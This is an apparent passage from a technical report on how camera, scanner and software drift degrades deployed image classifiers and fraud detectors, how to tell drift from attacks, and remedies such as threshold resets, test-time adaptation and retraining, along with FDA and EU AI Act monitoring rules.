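*IDNet* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for studying this problem. It contains 837,060 artificial images of documents from ten US states and ten European countries, with six forged versions of each genuine sample. The forgeries include swapped portraits, altered text and faces that blend two people. Guan and colleagues found that a fraud detector trained on one type of document, such as an Arizona driving licence, may not work on another, such as a document from Spain.

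Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on artificial cards of kinds the models had not been trained on. Even the strongest model missed more than 25% of the attacks at high-security settings. That figure measures missed forgeries, not false alarms. The same weakness could plausibly cause more false alarms on genuine foreign cards too, but a company entering a new country would have to measure them on genuine local cards. Otherwise it may reject many honest customers there and mistake the alarms for a wave of local fraud.

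### Where and when did the alarms begin?

If alarms suddenly rise, an operator can group them by source, capture the same scenes with the old and new equipment, ask who gains from the errors, and find the true labels for a sample. Each check is based on statistics, earlier cases or ordinary logic. The claim that together they can separate drift from attacks is based on this report's reasoning, not on trials of the whole procedure.

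Grouping is the cheapest check, because it uses records that the operator may already have. Useful groups include device model, software version, site, country and time of day. For identity cards, the year of issue can reveal a new design. The operator needs to compare rates, since a popular phone will produce many alarms even if nothing is wrong with it. In this made-up example, one phone model is receiving an update:

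| | Sessions | Alarms | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated phones of this model | 10,000 | 540 | 5.4% |
| Phones of this model without the update | 20,000 | 280 | 1.4% |
| All other phones | 70,000 | 980 | 1.4% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,800 | 1.8% |

The overall rate has risen only from 1.4% to 1.8%, but the rate on updated phones has almost quadrupled. Comparing updated phones with the same phone model before the update is especially useful because the owners are probably similar.

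Start times can provide even stronger evidence. In the Scottish breast-screening study, the machines' software was upgraded on different dates, and the jumps matched those dates. An attacker would have had to follow the upgrade schedule to produce the same pattern. A company that controls its own app can create such evidence by giving each new version to a random tenth of users first. If alarms rise only in that group, the update is almost certainly involved.

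This check depends on good records. Pitchai Muthu recommends that makers of industrial devices keep a history of changes to drivers and hardware settings, and that devices report where their updates came from. An app's version number alone won't show that a phone maker has changed the camera software the app uses.

A cluster of alarms doesn't prove drift, because a gang may use one phone model, target one branch or buy all its forgeries from one seller. Its campaign may also happen to begin in the week of an update. Records can also be false. Das and colleagues distinguish attacks in front of the camera from injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared image into the system. The device name attached to such an image may be fake too.

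### Repeating the same scenes

If the alarms cluster around an update, the operator can test whether the update causes alarms on images known to be genuine. Running stored files through the old and new software tests everything that happens after the camera saves the picture. To test the camera as well, the operator needs photographs of the same people or documents taken with an old and a new device, in the same place and light, much as Cidon and colleagues did with five phones.

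Suppose the operator photographs 200 staff members with both versions of a phone. The old version sets off 3 alarms and the new one 11. One person sets off an alarm on both, so 2 people do so only on the old version and 10 only on the new. If the update made no difference, each of those 12 people would be equally likely to set off the alarm on either version. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would then occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the update affects the alarm rate, and the test might take a day or two.

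Test conditions have to resemble real use. Testing on staff in a bright office would not have revealed the problem with system C. Known fakes, such as printed photographs, are also worth including, because an update may change how many attacks the software catches as well as how many honest users it rejects.

The test shows that the new phone can cause false alarms, but not that any particular flagged customer was genuine. The operator could subtract the false alarms expected from the update, but this would give only a rough estimate of how many alarms have another cause. With 11 alarms among 200 people, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. In 100,000 sessions, that is a range of about 7,000 alarms, so a large attack could go unnoticed. A more precise estimate would take thousands of photographs.

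### Does anyone gain from the errors?

An attacker causes errors on purpose, so it helps to ask who would want them. In the earlier invoice example, the reader took the tax for the total, so the supplier would be underpaid and had no reason to cause the mistake. If the errors had consistently led to overpayments into one recently changed bank account, an attack would be much more likely.

A person wrongly rejected by a face or document check usually gains nothing from it. An attacker wants the software to accept a fake, so the operator should also look at what happened after accepted sessions. Signs of an attack might include the same face under several names, a document number that appears twice, or many new accounts that send money to the same place.

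This check relies on judgement and has no established error rate. Drift can benefit someone by accident, for instance when a new invoice layout causes an overpayment. Attacks that fail, or that only test how the system responds, bring the attacker no visible gain. Some attackers may even want the system to reject honest users, so that complaints persuade the company to loosen its checks.

### What a sample of labels can settle

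The most direct check is for the operator to pick flagged cases at random and verify each person by some other means. Looking at the same picture again may not be enough, because a good forgery can also fool a person. Many passports and identity cards contain a chip that confirms the details cryptographically. Das and colleagues describe this as resistant to visual forgery, though it requires a suitable reader and isn't available in many remote checks.

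If reviewers check 200 random alarms and find no attack, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks is about 1.5%. This is strong evidence that most of the alarms are false. But at that limit, the 5,490 alarms in the low-light example could include about 80 attacks, so the operator can't dismiss the rest without review.

As in cancer screening, labels for flagged cases don't reveal the ones the software missed. In the same example, 5 missed attacks are spread among 94,510 accepted sessions, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. Targeted checks, such as a search for repeated faces, are more likely to find missed attacks, but they can't show how many remain.

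### An attack during drift

Even when the four checks show convincingly that an update caused most of the alarms, an attack may also be in progress. The false alarms make the attack harder to notice, whether or not the attacker knows about the update.

In the low-light example, the number of false alarms would vary by chance between sets of 100,000 sessions, with a standard deviation of about 71. If attacks doubled from 100 to 200, total alarms would rise by about 90, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In office light the standard deviation is only about 37, so a similar rise would stand out more. In practice both rises would be harder to notice, because conditions also vary from day to day.

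The operator's reaction can do further harm. Howard and colleagues warn that companies may feel pressure to accept more users even if that means catching fewer attacks, including in good conditions. For a rough calculation, suppose that scores follow bell curves with equal spread, that higher scores are more suspicious, and that the system catches 95% of attacks in office light. If the BPCER rises from 1.4% to 5.4% in low light, genuine users' scores have shifted up by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the company raises its threshold by the same amount for everyone, the BPCER in low light returns to 1.4%. But in office light, where neither the conditions nor the attacks have changed, the system now catches only about 85% of attacks, so it misses about three times as many as before.

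## What reduces the damage, and does a larger model suffice?

In the low-light example, raising the threshold only for dark photographs would have left detection in office light unchanged. Other remedies also work best when they match what has changed.

| Remedy | What it can repair | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old image processing | A known, reversible change of software or format | The new images have lost information |
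| Reset the threshold | Scores that rise or fall while the ranking holds | The ranking is worse too |
| Reweight for new class frequencies | Label shift | The classes also look different |
| Train on varied devices and sites | Covariate shift of a kind the developers anticipated | The variation was missing from training |
| Adapt at test time | Covariate shift, given large batches with mixed classes | Batches are small or contain one class |
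| Retrain on local labels | Most shifts, including concept shift | Labels are scarce or arrive late |

When the cause is known, restoring the old processing takes the least effort. For example, subtracting 1,000 from Sentinel-2 pixel values fully corrects the vegetation index. In several of the mammography studies, the model still ranked patients well, so a new threshold recovered most of the lost performance.

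### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, only the odds of meeting each class have changed, so the operator can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. If the share of sick patients moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

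When a model moves from a clinic where 10% of patients are sick to a screening programme where 1% are, its predicted odds of disease are multiplied by 1/11 to correct for the change. A predicted 50% chance of disease then becomes about 8%.

The operator may not know the new share, but can estimate it from the share of patients the model flags, $q$. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$q = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q-(1-c)}{s-(1-c)}$$

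Lipton and colleagues use a version of this method that works for any number of classes. In the earlier example, sensitivity was 90% and specificity was 95%. If the model flags 5.85% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 1%, which is correct.

Suppose a new scanner lowers specificity to 94% and the disease is no more common than before. The model flags 6.84% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2%. The operator would conclude that the disease had become twice as common and would adjust the probabilities in the wrong direction.

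### Training on variety, then on local labels

Training on images taken with several phones or processed with several image libraries made models more consistent in the experiments by Cidon and colleagues and in *SysNoise*. Pathology researchers have applied the same idea to scanners. Carloni and colleagues add a penalty called ScanGen while fine-tuning a model for a particular task, and report that it reduces scanner bias. The method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trains a small add-on to the encoder so that small images of the same spot of tissue give similar outputs across different scanners and stains. It doesn't need diagnoses.

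Artificial variation is a weaker substitute for real variation. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models that coped better with simulated noise, blur or weather often had little or no advantage on unaltered photographs from a new source. But artificial changes can help when they resemble the real shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, strong data augmentation greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the variation in how well models worked at a new hospital.

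Local labels are the most general remedy, and the only one in the table that can teach a model a new labelling rule. The risk is that the model gets worse elsewhere. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes earlier work by Wortsman and colleagues that reduces this risk by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

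For CLIP, this averaging gave a good compromise between accuracy on the new task and accuracy under other shifts. The averaged model is no slower than the original. The operator still has to choose $\alpha$ and should test the result on images from both the old sites and the new one.

### How a model can adapt without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, from unlabelled images alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the best-known method, the one that did badly with new decoders in *SysNoise*. It works on the network's normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a common scale. A value $h$ becomes

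$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and the network learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. Tent then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of new images, for example 64, and replace $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the mean and standard deviation in that batch.
2. Classify the images and calculate how uncertain the answers are.
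3. Adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to make the answers less uncertain, and leave all other weights alone.
4. Use the adjusted values for the next batch.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 with a new camera. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above average for that camera. Using the stored training mean and standard deviation would put it three above, an error that step 1 corrects.

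The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Step 3 pushes answers towards lower entropy, which can raise accuracy because confident answers are generally more often right, even on damaged images. The adjustment is fast because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the weights.

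Wang and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. The error rate was 44.0% with Tent and 49.9% when they updated only the means and standard deviations. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) looks at each kind and strength of damage separately, using small photographs from CIFAR-10.

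| Strength of damage | No adaptation | Step 1 only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Most of the benefit came from step 1, which gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.3 for the full method. Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. Adaptation is therefore a poor choice when drift barely reduces the original model's accuracy.

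### When the batch misleads

Step 1 treats an unusual average in the batch as an effect of the camera, even when the animals caused it. If a herd of zebras walks past a camera trap, nearly every picture in the batch contains stripes. The average for any stripe feature is high, and subtracting it weakens the evidence that the animals are zebras. If a batch has only one image, the software subtracts that image's own average, which removes some of the information that distinguishes it from other images.

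Step 3 can make things worse, because a model can reach very low entropy by giving every image the same answer with full confidence, and the entropy formula does not penalise this.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, measured both problems on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also tested their own method, SAR, which ignores images whose predictions are very uncertain, favours weights that can change slightly with little effect, and resets the model if its entropy falls suspiciously low.

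| Accuracy | ResNet-50, no adaptation | ResNet-50, Tent | Transformer, no adaptation | Transformer, Tent | Transformer, SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| One image at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| All kinds of damage mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would score 0.1%. The transformer did better partly because its normalisation layers calculate their averages within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. It could still collapse, though, and when the images were sorted, Tent lowered its accuracy on snowy pictures from 15.8% to 7.7%.

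In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), larger batches helped a ResNet-50 when several kinds of image damage were mixed, but the model was still less accurate than when it adapted to each kind separately. An operator with five scanners should therefore probably adapt a separate copy of the model to each one. Another option is to reset the model after every image, so the order of the images doesn't matter. MEMO, which does this, took about 500 times as long as Tent to process 50,000 images.

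Researchers have since extended test-time adaptation to vision-language models. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports accuracy 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method for CLIP on four collections of unusual or newly gathered photographs and drawings. These gains are small compared with the losses in Niu and colleagues' tests.

Tests on artificially damaged images may also make adaptation look more useful than it is with a real camera. In the 2025 study that produced ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek and colleagues applied the adaptation method Tent to photographs taken on auto exposure. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 32.0% on pictures of a screen and rose from 13.1% to 16.0% on pictures of prints.

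### Should the model choose the exposure?

Baek and colleagues proposed changing the photograph instead of the model. Their system, Lens, photographs a scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, runs the model on each picture, and keeps the one that gives the most confident answer. For a scene $s$ and a setting $p$, it chooses

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \max_k P(k \mid x_{s,p})$$

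where $x_{s,p}$ is the photograph and $P(k \mid x_{s,p})$ the model's probability for class $k$. Taking all 27 photographs needs 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 fastest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds, with little loss of accuracy on the screen pictures but a larger one on the prints.

Baek and colleagues report that accuracy, averaged over 12 models, rose from 59.8% with auto exposure to 85.6% with Lens on pictures of a screen, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on pictures of prints. They acknowledge that the method depends on the model's confidence, so it could select a bad picture if the model is overconfident.

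Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 20 of the same images, five levels of light and the same 27 manual settings. They printed the images at two sizes and photographed each print with and without zoom, which made four set-ups. The last row of the table covers the original photographs of the same 20 images.

| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
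| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Original photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |

Auto exposure scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than Lens in all four new set-ups. With only 20 images, those differences are too small to show that it is really better, but Lens's earlier 20-point advantage had disappeared. The choice of images can't explain that loss, because the images were the same.

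Lens scored about the same on the original photographs (49.0%) and the small prints (52.3%), whereas auto exposure scored 28.4% on the original photographs and 53.9% on the small prints. Lens therefore seems to have looked so good in the original study mainly because auto exposure did so badly there. Auto exposure may have done badly because the camera set its exposure for a large white page, which left the small picture on it too dark. Yuan and colleagues also suggest differences in printing, lighting and cameras, but could not determine which of these mattered.

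Some models also differed from the average. On the large prints without zoom, Lens beat auto exposure by 2 to 9 points for four of the 12 models, all four of them older convolutional networks. A device with a small, old network might still benefit from Lens.

A pilot test with real objects also favoured auto exposure, 62.5% to 51.4%, but it used only four objects (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of light. Each model classified just 12 scenes, so one scene could change its score by more than eight percentage points.

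Using the correct label to choose the best of 27 settings gained 8 to 25 points over auto exposure in the four print set-ups. As in the earlier exposure tests, this figure is optimistic because each model had 27 chances to be right. Still, the 27 photographs often included good ones, but the model's confidence did not reliably identify them.

### Do more accurate models cope better?

Larger models usually score higher on standard tests, and Taori and colleagues found that such scores predict accuracy under natural shifts very well. *Accuracy on the Line* extended this to satellite images, animals and other subjects. When its researchers plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy after, the points lay close to a line:

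$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{after}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{before}}) + b$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models on the satellite images in FMoW, and over 99% among 219 models on a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set. Old and new designs fell on the same line, as did models trained for longer or on more images from the same source.

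The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, the line gives:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 78% | 12 |
| 95% | 87% | 8 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

Improving a model from 80% to 95% roughly halves its loss, although it has only moved along the line. Taori and colleagues therefore measure "effective robustness", the amount by which a model beats the line:

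$$\rho = A_{\text{after}} - \beta(A_{\text{before}})$$

where $\beta(A_{\text{before}})$ is the accuracy that the line predicts. A model with a positive $\rho$ does better under the shift than its ordinary score suggests. A buyer who only wants the most accurate model can ignore $\rho$, but it matters to anyone who claims that a method makes models more robust.

Few methods had a positive $\rho$ on several natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, but the gains were small and unreliable, and none came close to removing the loss in accuracy. A network trained on 11,000 image classes scored 2.1 points above the line, and some trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.2 points below it.

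The line also does not hold in some important practical cases. On Camelyon17's tissue images, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. A hospital choosing between two such models would learn almost nothing from their ordinary test scores.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data if the training data are noisy and the images contain irrelevant features that a model can use to fit the noise. These conditions are realistic, since wrong labels and hospital-specific colours are both common in medical images, but the proof covers only a simple linear classifier.

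### What newer foundation models add

The large encoders of 2025 are clearly better under many shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by about 10 points on artistic versions of ImageNet objects, 6 on sketches and 13 on household objects in unusual positions. DINOv3, which learned from images without human labels, also had the best result on the artificially damaged images in ImageNet-C.

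Model size explains only part of such gains. *CNS-Bench* (2025) increases the strength of a shift step by step and measures accuracy at each stage.

| Model | No shift | Strongest shift |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 92% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 93% | 80% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 81% | 67% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 87% | 82% |

The large ConvNeXt has about seven times as many parameters as the tiny one but lost nearly as much accuracy. CLIP's large transformer was less accurate than both before the shift but more accurate after it. CLIP's varied training data can't fully explain this, because the CLIP version of ResNet-50 lost 14 points. The two CLIP networks differ in both size and design, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two.

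None of the 20 specialised pathology foundation models that *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises was fully robust, with robustness scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877. Large language models did much better than an older method on unseen invoice templates, though some of the improvement may be due to easier templates.

A larger model also can't recover information that the camera failed to record. In the original prints experiment, DINOv2's largest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 53% on auto exposure and 100% at the best possible setting on the 20 images that Yuan and colleagues reused. More training data can't help a model detect that a clinic changed its grading scale last week, either. The operator needs a better photograph for the first problem and new labels for the second.

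### Rules for monitoring and changing a model

Medical device makers can't always apply these remedies immediately. In the United States, retraining an authorised AI device may require another review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let companies get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

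In its final guidance on these plans, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of mammography software might specify how it will calculate a new threshold after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, and which test results would stop it from using that threshold. A method like Tent would be harder to cover because it changes the model with every batch, so nobody can test each version beforehand.

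A plan for changes is useful only if someone notices that a change is needed. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before sale) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment don't count as substantial. American change control plans work in a similar way.

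The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Article 72 does not prescribe a drift test or a maximum loss of accuracy, so providers will have to choose their own.
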